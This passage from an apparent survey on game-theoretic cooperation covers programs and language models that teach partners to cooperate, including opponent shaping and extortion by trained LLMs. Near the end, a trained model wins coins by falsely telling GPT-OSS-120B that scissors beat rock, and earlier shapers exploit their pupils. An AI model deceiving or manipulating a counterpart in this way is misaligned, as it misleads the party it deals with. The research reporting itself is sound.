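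The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken show why imitation is harder to exploit. Suppose an imitator starts by cooperating, then always copies whichever player's move earned more in the last round, and repeats its own move after a tie. If the opponent defects in Chicken, it earns 3.5 to the imitator's 1.5, so the imitator switches to defection. From then on, the imitator never earns less than the opponent, so it never switches back. The opponent can then get at most 1.5 a round, when it could have had 3 if it had always cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, a single defection makes the imitator defect forever, as grim trigger would, although the imitator's rule includes no deliberate punishment.

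In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) tested whether S++ could deal with people. S++ starts with its most ambitious teacher and follower strategies and lowers its demands if they fail. They recruited 58 people, almost all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at one university. Each played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, for at least 50 rounds. Their partners were another person, S++, a program that learned best responses, and a program similar to tit-for-tat. The participants could see both players' payoffs but didn't know what kind of partner they had.

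S++ earned about as much with human partners as people earned with each other, while the best-response learner earned less. Two copies of S++ did better than two people in every game except Chicken. In Chicken, each copy began by trying to bully the other, and the two sometimes needed more than 50 rounds to settle on cooperation.

However, earning as much as people was a low standard, because the people often failed to compromise with each other. In a user study with the same three main kinds of player, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) found in *Cooperating with machines* that S++ and a human partner cooperated, meaning they played the Nash bargaining solution, in less than 30% of rounds. S++ could cooperate quickly with a copy of itself, but a person couldn't see clearly enough from its moves alone which outcome it was aiming for.

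### A robot that explains its punishments

People who can talk to each other can propose a deal before anyone makes a sacrifice, and can announce a threat without first carrying it out. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because sending them doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. In 2015, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues gave S++ a way to send them (*Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*).

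Most learning programs would have little to say, because their decisions come from tables of numbers that mean nothing to a partner. S++ chooses among complete strategies, and each has a purpose that a person can understand. Oudah and colleagues wrote two kinds of message for these strategies:

- *Feedback* concerned the past. The program praised a good result, insulted a partner who had cheated, and named the move that the partner should have made.
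- *Plans* concerned the future. The program proposed a target, warned that it would punish deviations, announced when it had forgiven the partner, and admitted when it had changed its mind.

They tested these messages in two games that take several moves per round. In one, players crossed a maze whose payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 16 if both cooperated and 7 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 22 and the other player got 0. In the other game, players took turns picking blocks to make sets. The best set was worth 40 and left the other player a set worth 10, so players who alternated between the two sets from round to round averaged 25 each. A safer arrangement gave both players 18 in every round.

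Each of two studies had 48 participants, who played each game for a little over 50 rounds. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 12, that had reached the best cooperative outcome by round 50. (Oudah and colleagues divided some pairs between two outcomes.)

| Pair | Messages | Maze | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | None | 3 | 2 |
| Two people | Free conversation | 12 | 7 |
| Person and S++ | None | 5 | 1.5 |
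| Person and S++ | Feedback only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Person and S++ | Feedback and plans | 9.5 | 9 |

Feedback and plans together significantly raised the payoffs of S++ in the last ten rounds compared with silence (p = 0.003), but feedback alone did not (p = 0.234). Feedback already told people which move the program had responded to negatively. The plans seem to have helped by also telling them what it would do next, so they could see that cooperation would bring rewards and that punishment would end.

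Some of the improvement over the silent matches could come from a robot's presence. In the silent matches, people didn't know what kind of partner they had, while in the others a small humanoid robot sat in front of them and spoke the messages. The robot's presence doesn't explain the difference between feedback alone and feedback with plans, because the same robot spoke in both conditions, but each of those groups had only 12 people.

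### S# also listens

The 2015 robot ignored anything its partner said. Crandall and colleagues fixed this in a program called S# (pronounced "S sharp"). At the start of each round, each player chooses messages from a fixed list and sends them before seeing the other's. S# then looks for strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal and could give it a payoff at least as high as its current aspiration. If no strategy meets both conditions, it ignores the proposal.

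A bully therefore can't talk S# into a bad deal, because proposals don't lower S#'s aspiration. The bully can still lower it by repeatedly refusing to cooperate, as with S++.

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played a total of 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a third game, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. The results for the three kinds of pair were as follows:

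| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Seldom cooperated | Cooperated twice as often |
| Person and S# | Seldom cooperated | Cooperated twice as often |
| Two copies of S# | Cooperated about as often as the other pairs did with messages | Cooperated far more consistently than either of the other pairs |

The messages mainly helped players start cooperating sooner. Two copies of S# then did better than two people because they kept cooperating once they had started and usually did what they had said they would, while many people did neither. People who broke off cooperation nearly always lowered their own payoff. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of them would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S#. The estimate assumes that nothing else in people's behaviour would have changed.

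S# sent significantly more hateful and threatening messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated it about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many couldn't tell whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The setting made the program's task easier. There were only two players, both knew all the payoffs, and each could see every move the other made. S# calculates its strategies from these payoffs, so it didn't have to find out what its partner wanted. It also didn't have to interpret ordinary speech, because the messages came from a fixed list. Crandall and colleagues used five games across all their studies of S# with people.

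### Why a silent machine teaches people badly

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) investigated why S# does so much worse with people when it can't talk. They used the block-sharing game again, with real money and 15-round matches.

In the first experiment, 20 pairs of people played the game. None of the ten pairs who had to stay silent took turns collecting the best set. Most settled for the safer arrangement, in which both players collect a moderately valuable set in every round. Taking turns was common among the pairs who could talk, and people in this group earned $1.08 a round instead of $0.67.

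One of the talking pairs combined words with punishment much as S# does. After the two players discussed taking turns, the first kept the best set for three rounds, reasoning that he could bully his partner because he picked first. The second player wondered aloud whether to retaliate, then retaliated in round 6, and neither completed a set. In round 7, the first player gave up the best set, and they took turns until the end.

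Pairs of S# often learned to take turns even in silence, and they almost never chose the safer arrangement, which gives a lower payoff than the program's initial aspiration. People have a different worry with a silent partner, who might return the favour if given the best set but might also take it for weakness.

Whiting and colleagues then had 45 people play against a robot controlled by S#. When the robot sent no signals, people cooperated with it in only about 25% of rounds, and both players often lost money by spoiling each other's sets. When the robot announced its strategy, showed feelings and awareness of its surroundings, or did both, cooperation was more than twice as common. In Oudah and colleagues' experiment, feedback alone made no clear difference, so the two studies' results differ on how much a machine gains by expressing itself without announcing its plans.

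The robot's appearance wasn't the main problem. In a further test, ten people played in silence against a human who secretly followed S#'s instructions. These pairs fought significantly more than pairs of ordinary players (p = 0.014), and the ten participants earned about half as much as people with an ordinary partner. The difference in overall cooperation was less certain (p = 0.087).

Talking didn't make the robot a fair teacher either. In 12 of the 22 matches in which it announced its strategy, it proposed at least once that it always get the best set, while people made the same demand for themselves in only four. Over all matches, the robot earned $0.90 a round and its human partners earned $0.61.

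Whiting and colleagues suggest that machines should consider people's attitudes to risk and fairness as well as the size of the payoffs. One way would be to give a machine a detailed model of human behaviour and have it calculate the best response. When it couldn't talk, such a machine might accept the safer arrangement that people prefer when they play in silence. But Whiting and colleagues warn that adapting to people in this way could cause a machine to miss chances to reach a more profitable arrangement.

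## Does teaching work on neural networks and language models?

Crandall and colleagues could calculate S#'s strategies in advance because they had the games' payoffs. Many games are too complicated for that. In a video game, for example, a player makes hundreds of small moves, none of them labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Programs for such games usually use a neural network, which has many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns what the player sees into a probability for each possible move.

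A neural network pupil learns by gradient updates, small changes to its weights that make well-rewarded moves more likely. A language model, which is a large network that writes text by predicting the next word, can also adapt without any change to its weights, because the text it responds to includes the earlier rounds of the match. Researchers call this in-context learning. Gradient updates usually need many matches to have an effect, but the effect lasts until further training changes it. In-context learning works within a single match, but its effect ends once the model no longer has that text.

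### Recognising defection in a video game

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to games whose moves aren't labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Their main test was Coins, in which two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours on a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. The players' combined score is highest if each collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

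Their program, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), uses two policies, which are rules for choosing a move in each situation. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the cooperative policy by letting two networks play each other and rewarding both with the sum of their scores. For the safe policy, they rewarded each network with its own score only. In Coins, the first pair learned to leave each other's coins alone, and the second pair took every coin they could reach. During a game, amTFT switches between the two policies as follows:

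1. Start with the cooperative policy.
2. When the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy wouldn't have made, simulate how the game would go on from each of the two moves if both players cooperated from then on.
3. Add the difference in the partner's average score to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, play the safe policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
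5. Clear the total and return to cooperation, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

The total resembles SPaM's guilt account, except that amTFT estimates it by simulation. Judging a partner by its gains matters because there are often many ways to cooperate, such as different routes to the same coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of grim trigger that defected permanently after any move its own cooperative policy wouldn't have made. It treated harmless detours as defections, and two copies of it did no better than two selfish players. The table gives average scores per game of Coins.

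| Program | Score against a copy of itself | Score against the selfish policy | Selfish policy's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 32 |

amTFT falls back on the safe policy but always returns to cooperation. A partner that never learns can exploit each return, which is how the selfish policy gets 32 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last. Even without this change, the scores imply that amTFT earns more than a selfish player if fewer than about two thirds of its partners are always selfish and the rest use amTFT.

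Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT as a teacher by keeping its strategy fixed and training a new, selfish network against it in Coins. The new network learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more points than two selfish players would get. Networks trained against the unconditional cooperator or the selfish policy learned to take every coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich also used amTFT in a version of Pong where the best joint result is for nobody to score, but they couldn't repeat the teaching experiment there because training was unstable.

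### Judging how a partner learns

amTFT learns both its policies before the game begins. If both players are still learning as they play, a partner that takes the wrong coin may be selfish or may simply not know better yet. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, therefore designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which asks whether the partner is learning to cooperate.

L-TFT trains one policy to maximise the players' total reward and another to minimise the partner's reward. It also keeps two models of the partner. The first assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the total reward, with some random exploration, while the second is fitted to the partner's moves without that assumption. At the end of each 20-step episode, L-TFT compares how well the two models fit the partner's moves. If the second model fits clearly better, L-TFT punishes the partner for one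 episode. It announces the punishment so that a partner also using L-TFT doesn't mistake it for a defection and punish back.

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in Coins and in a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two copies of L-TFT learned to cooperate with each other in both games. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulated L-TFT's test and acted selfishly whenever it predicted it would not be detected. The exploiter also ended up cooperating in long matches.

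In shorter matches, the result depended on how much evidence L-TFT required. Over 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, two lenient copies averaged −1.11 each, while two strict copies averaged −1.28 and −1.20, probably because they wrongly detected defection more often. But an exploiter that assumed a lenient test got −0.98 against the lenient version, which got −1.41. Against the strict version, the same exploiter got −1.81 and L-TFT got −0.91.

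L-TFT did badly against an ordinary learner trained to maximize only its own reward. It punished this learner but earned little itself, and it has nothing else to try when a partner doesn't respond. Clifton and Riché regard the loss as an expected consequence of using a threat. Timing may be part of the problem. L-TFT tests for defection only at the end of an episode, so the learner may have trouble connecting the punishment with the moves that caused it. Littman and Stone's learner without memory had the same difficulty with a delay of one round.

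### Steering the pupil's updates

In opponent shaping, a teacher takes account of how its own behaviour will change the pupil's next update. An early method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018). Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of the teacher and the pupil, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, as if the pupil's weights were fixed. A LOLA learner tries to raise its payoff after the pupil has taken a learning step of size $\eta$:

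$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that LOLA's inventors had seen ordinary learners defect continually in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and were surprised when LOLA learners rediscovered tit-for-tat. LOLA requires knowledge of the pupil's payoffs and learning rule, and accounts for only one update ahead. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) treats a long series of matches as one larger game, in which the pupil learns between matches and the teacher maximises its own total payoff. It rediscovered extortion, which makes cooperation worthwhile for the pupil while the teacher takes most of the gain. Neither method has a separate fallback, and neither can influence the learning of an opponent whose strategy is fixed.

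A recent experiment shows that shaping an opponent can be powerful but can also cause trouble. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network called DUOS to act as a player's learning rule. After each 20-round match, DUOS uses the moves and the player's own rewards to change the player's strategy for the next match. It doesn't need the opponent's payoffs, weights or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained it to earn high lifetime payoffs against ordinary learners, copies of itself, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit it.

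In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner each began by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. This result depended on the order of the lessons, because when DUOS used its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had first made cooperation attractive and then exploited it, much like the teacher in Overman's game of training and harvesting. Two copies of DUOS, however, cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

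DUOS has no rule for giving up, and this hurt it in Chicken. Lee and colleagues matched the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma against M-FOS and a related program, SHAPER, which both drove straight on. DUOS didn't yield either, so they mostly crashed and got 0, whereas a player that yields gets 1. The tournament included no fixed strategies. In Coins, a version of DUOS trained for that game learned much like an ordinary learner and didn't shape its opponents. The evidence that DUOS can teach therefore comes only from small matrix games, in which a table gives the payoffs for each round.

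### One language model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the M-FOS approach to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, trains one copy of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, to shape another. Each model receives the payoffs and the last round's moves, then outputs a single letter for its move. The shaper also receives the frequency of each outcome so far.

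A training trial consists of five successive matches of 20 rounds. The pupil updates its weights after every match to raise its payoff. The shaper updates its own weights only after the whole trial, to raise its total payoff over all five matches. It can therefore learn to accept a lower payoff in the first match to earn more once the pupil has changed.

Garcia Segura and colleagues compared each shaper and its pupil with two ordinary learners. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. In their game of Chicken, both players got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

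| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each, averaged over runs | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper taught the pupil to give in. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper quickly reduced its own cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the pupil cooperating, and then reduced it further.

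Shaping helped both players when the shaper gained most from cooperation. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together, but either can hunt hares for a guaranteed payoff. Most pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag. In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and left the pupil's payoffs unchanged. The pupil learned to cooperate, even though it still had a reason to defect in any single round.

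The pupil did poorly in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where it could have guaranteed itself 1 a round by always defecting. If it had earned at least that much, the shaper could have averaged at most about 3.67, so the shaper's result depends partly on how badly the pupil learned. The pupil probably learned badly because a model that almost never defects gets little evidence of what defecting would earn. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the moves in reverse order, both models began by cooperating almost every time, and in some runs they hardly changed. Adding a reward for trying both moves solved this problem, and the shaper again got nearly everything.

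They also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. An ordinary learner that could see the counts of past outcomes from the current match still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the letters used for the moves affected how aggressively the opponent started. The ordinary learner with these counts usually got its way with one set of letters but always gave way when the opponent's letters were different, whereas ShapeLLM won with both sets.

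ShapeLLM has no fallback if teaching fails. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers only against other learners, so their experiments don't show how ShapeLLM would play against an opponent that never changes its strategy. All five games were matrix games with two moves per player.

### When both players adapt and extort

ShapeLLM's pupils didn't try to shape it in return. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied small networks, not language models, that had a memory of the match and could both influence their partner and adapt to it. The networks played 100-round matches of a prisoner's dilemma that paid 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it got 2 and the other got −1.

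Weis and colleagues first showed how cooperation could arise in three separate steps:

1. *Learning to adapt.* They trained a network against many fixed strategies. Each strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nothing told the network which strategy it faced. It learned to work this out from the moves and to find the best response within the match.
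2. *Learning to extort.* They froze this network and trained a second one against it. The first network cooperated when that seemed to pay, so the second learned to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping the larger share for itself.
3. *Extorting each other.* They then trained two of these extorters against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate more during the match, and gradient updates reinforced the change from one match to the next. The pair moved towards mutual cooperation.

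As calculated earlier, two fixed extortioners who play each other are stuck with the mutual-defection payoff. These networks could escape it because each still responded to the other's pressure.

The second step didn't always give the extorter a high payoff. With Weis and colleagues' main training method, in which the network predicts how the match will continue and favours the moves that look best, the extorter averaged about 0.9 a round, more than its partner got but slightly less than mutual cooperation would have given it. With a more standard method, the extorter averaged about 1.25. The third step was also less reliable with the standard method, and some of its five runs eventually collapsed into mutual defection.

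Finally, Weis and colleagues combined all the steps in a single training process. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against random fixed strategies. On average over ten runs, networks trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when the networks trained only against other learners, or when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each match which kind of opponent they faced. In both cases, a network no longer had to work out the kind of opponent from that opponent's moves, so it had less reason to become an adaptive player that another can influence. Pedersen and Crandall's networks, which chose among ready-made strategies, also adapted better after more varied practice.

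Networks trained in the mixed pool need no separate fallback, because they follow and teach with the same strategy. Early in training, they already tried to extort other learners at the start of a match but mostly defected against fixed opponents that didn't return cooperation. However, the ability to follow also made extortion possible in the second step. The network extorted in that experiment was trained only against fixed strategies, so the result doesn't show how well networks from the mixed pool would resist a determined extorter. Weis and colleagues expect the same process to work for language models, because language models already learn in context and train on varied material, but they tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma.

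### Language models without special training

A teacher could try to teach an ordinary language model during a match, without changing its weights. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that language models cooperate at high rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly by cooperating unconditionally or using strategies like tit-for-tat. But their cooperation hardly depends on the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating, even though in theory these determine whether cooperation is worthwhile.

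A high rate of cooperation with tit-for-tat is weak evidence that tit-for-tat taught the model anything, because the model might have cooperated anyway. To show that the rewards and punishments mattered, an experimenter would also need to show that the model cooperates less with partners whose moves don't depend on its own. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) included matches against 13 fixed strategies, among them tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant cooperation. As its title indicates, models from different companies and generations differed in how they cooperated, so a strategy that teaches one model to cooperate may fail with another.

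How an experimenter presents the match also affects what a model can learn. In that study, the prompt specified ten rounds. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to tit-for-tat is then to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, for 32 points instead of 30. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model sees only the ten most recent rounds. If it defects once against the grim trigger, that defection eventually drops out of view while the punishment continues. The model then can't distinguish the grim trigger from a constant defector. Tit-for-tat doesn't have this problem, because it punishes in the next round.

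*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single agent playing the equilibrium strategy could make cooperation collapse across a group of language models.

### Teaching through bargaining and conversation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on language models outside matrix games. It uses two bargaining games in addition to the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, two players divide hats, books and balls without discussion. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. Both state how many of each item they want, and if their combined requests exceed what is available, the game divides the items in proportion to those requests.

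In the second game, Trust-and-Split, two players can exchange messages before dividing ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If both players always ask for all the coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points a round. If they honestly reveal their hands and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, they average 50.

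Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but still requested all the coins. LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights, so Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which requires less computation.

An advantage measures how much better a move turns out than the player would have expected in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the player's own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

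$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts rounds that are further apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the player has been doing well recently and negative if it has been doing badly. Training therefore strengthens moves that help the partner after good rounds and weakens them after bad ones, which encourages reciprocity.

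Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, in this way and paired it with greedy and unconditionally cooperative players. The table shows average payoffs per round, in the order the players are named.

| Pair | Silent division | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
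| Reciprocal and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The reciprocal model falls back to greedy play after its partner becomes greedy, then returns to cooperation when the partner changes. Against a permanently greedy partner, it scored only 0.5 points a round less in the silent game and 1.3 less in Trust-and-Split than it would have by being greedy from the start. It also took advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally.

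To test whether the reciprocal model could teach, Piche and colleagues froze its weights and trained a new selfish model against it in Trust-and-Split. The new model learned to cooperate. They trained another selfish model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without the reciprocal model's special training, and this learner began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps. In some rounds, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both opponents were using little reasoning, so a stronger model, or the same models with more reasoning, might do better.

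An untrained model told to reciprocate played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the bargaining games. Models trained without the added term became greedy in every game. Varied opponents mattered here too. Piche and colleagues had the model practise against both current and earlier versions of itself, and when they left out the earlier versions, it became greedy in the silent game.

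Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but using the trained model doesn't. Training was also unreliable, and in two of the eight runs the model ended up greedy. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from a different family, all three runs failed and the model began to produce malformed replies.
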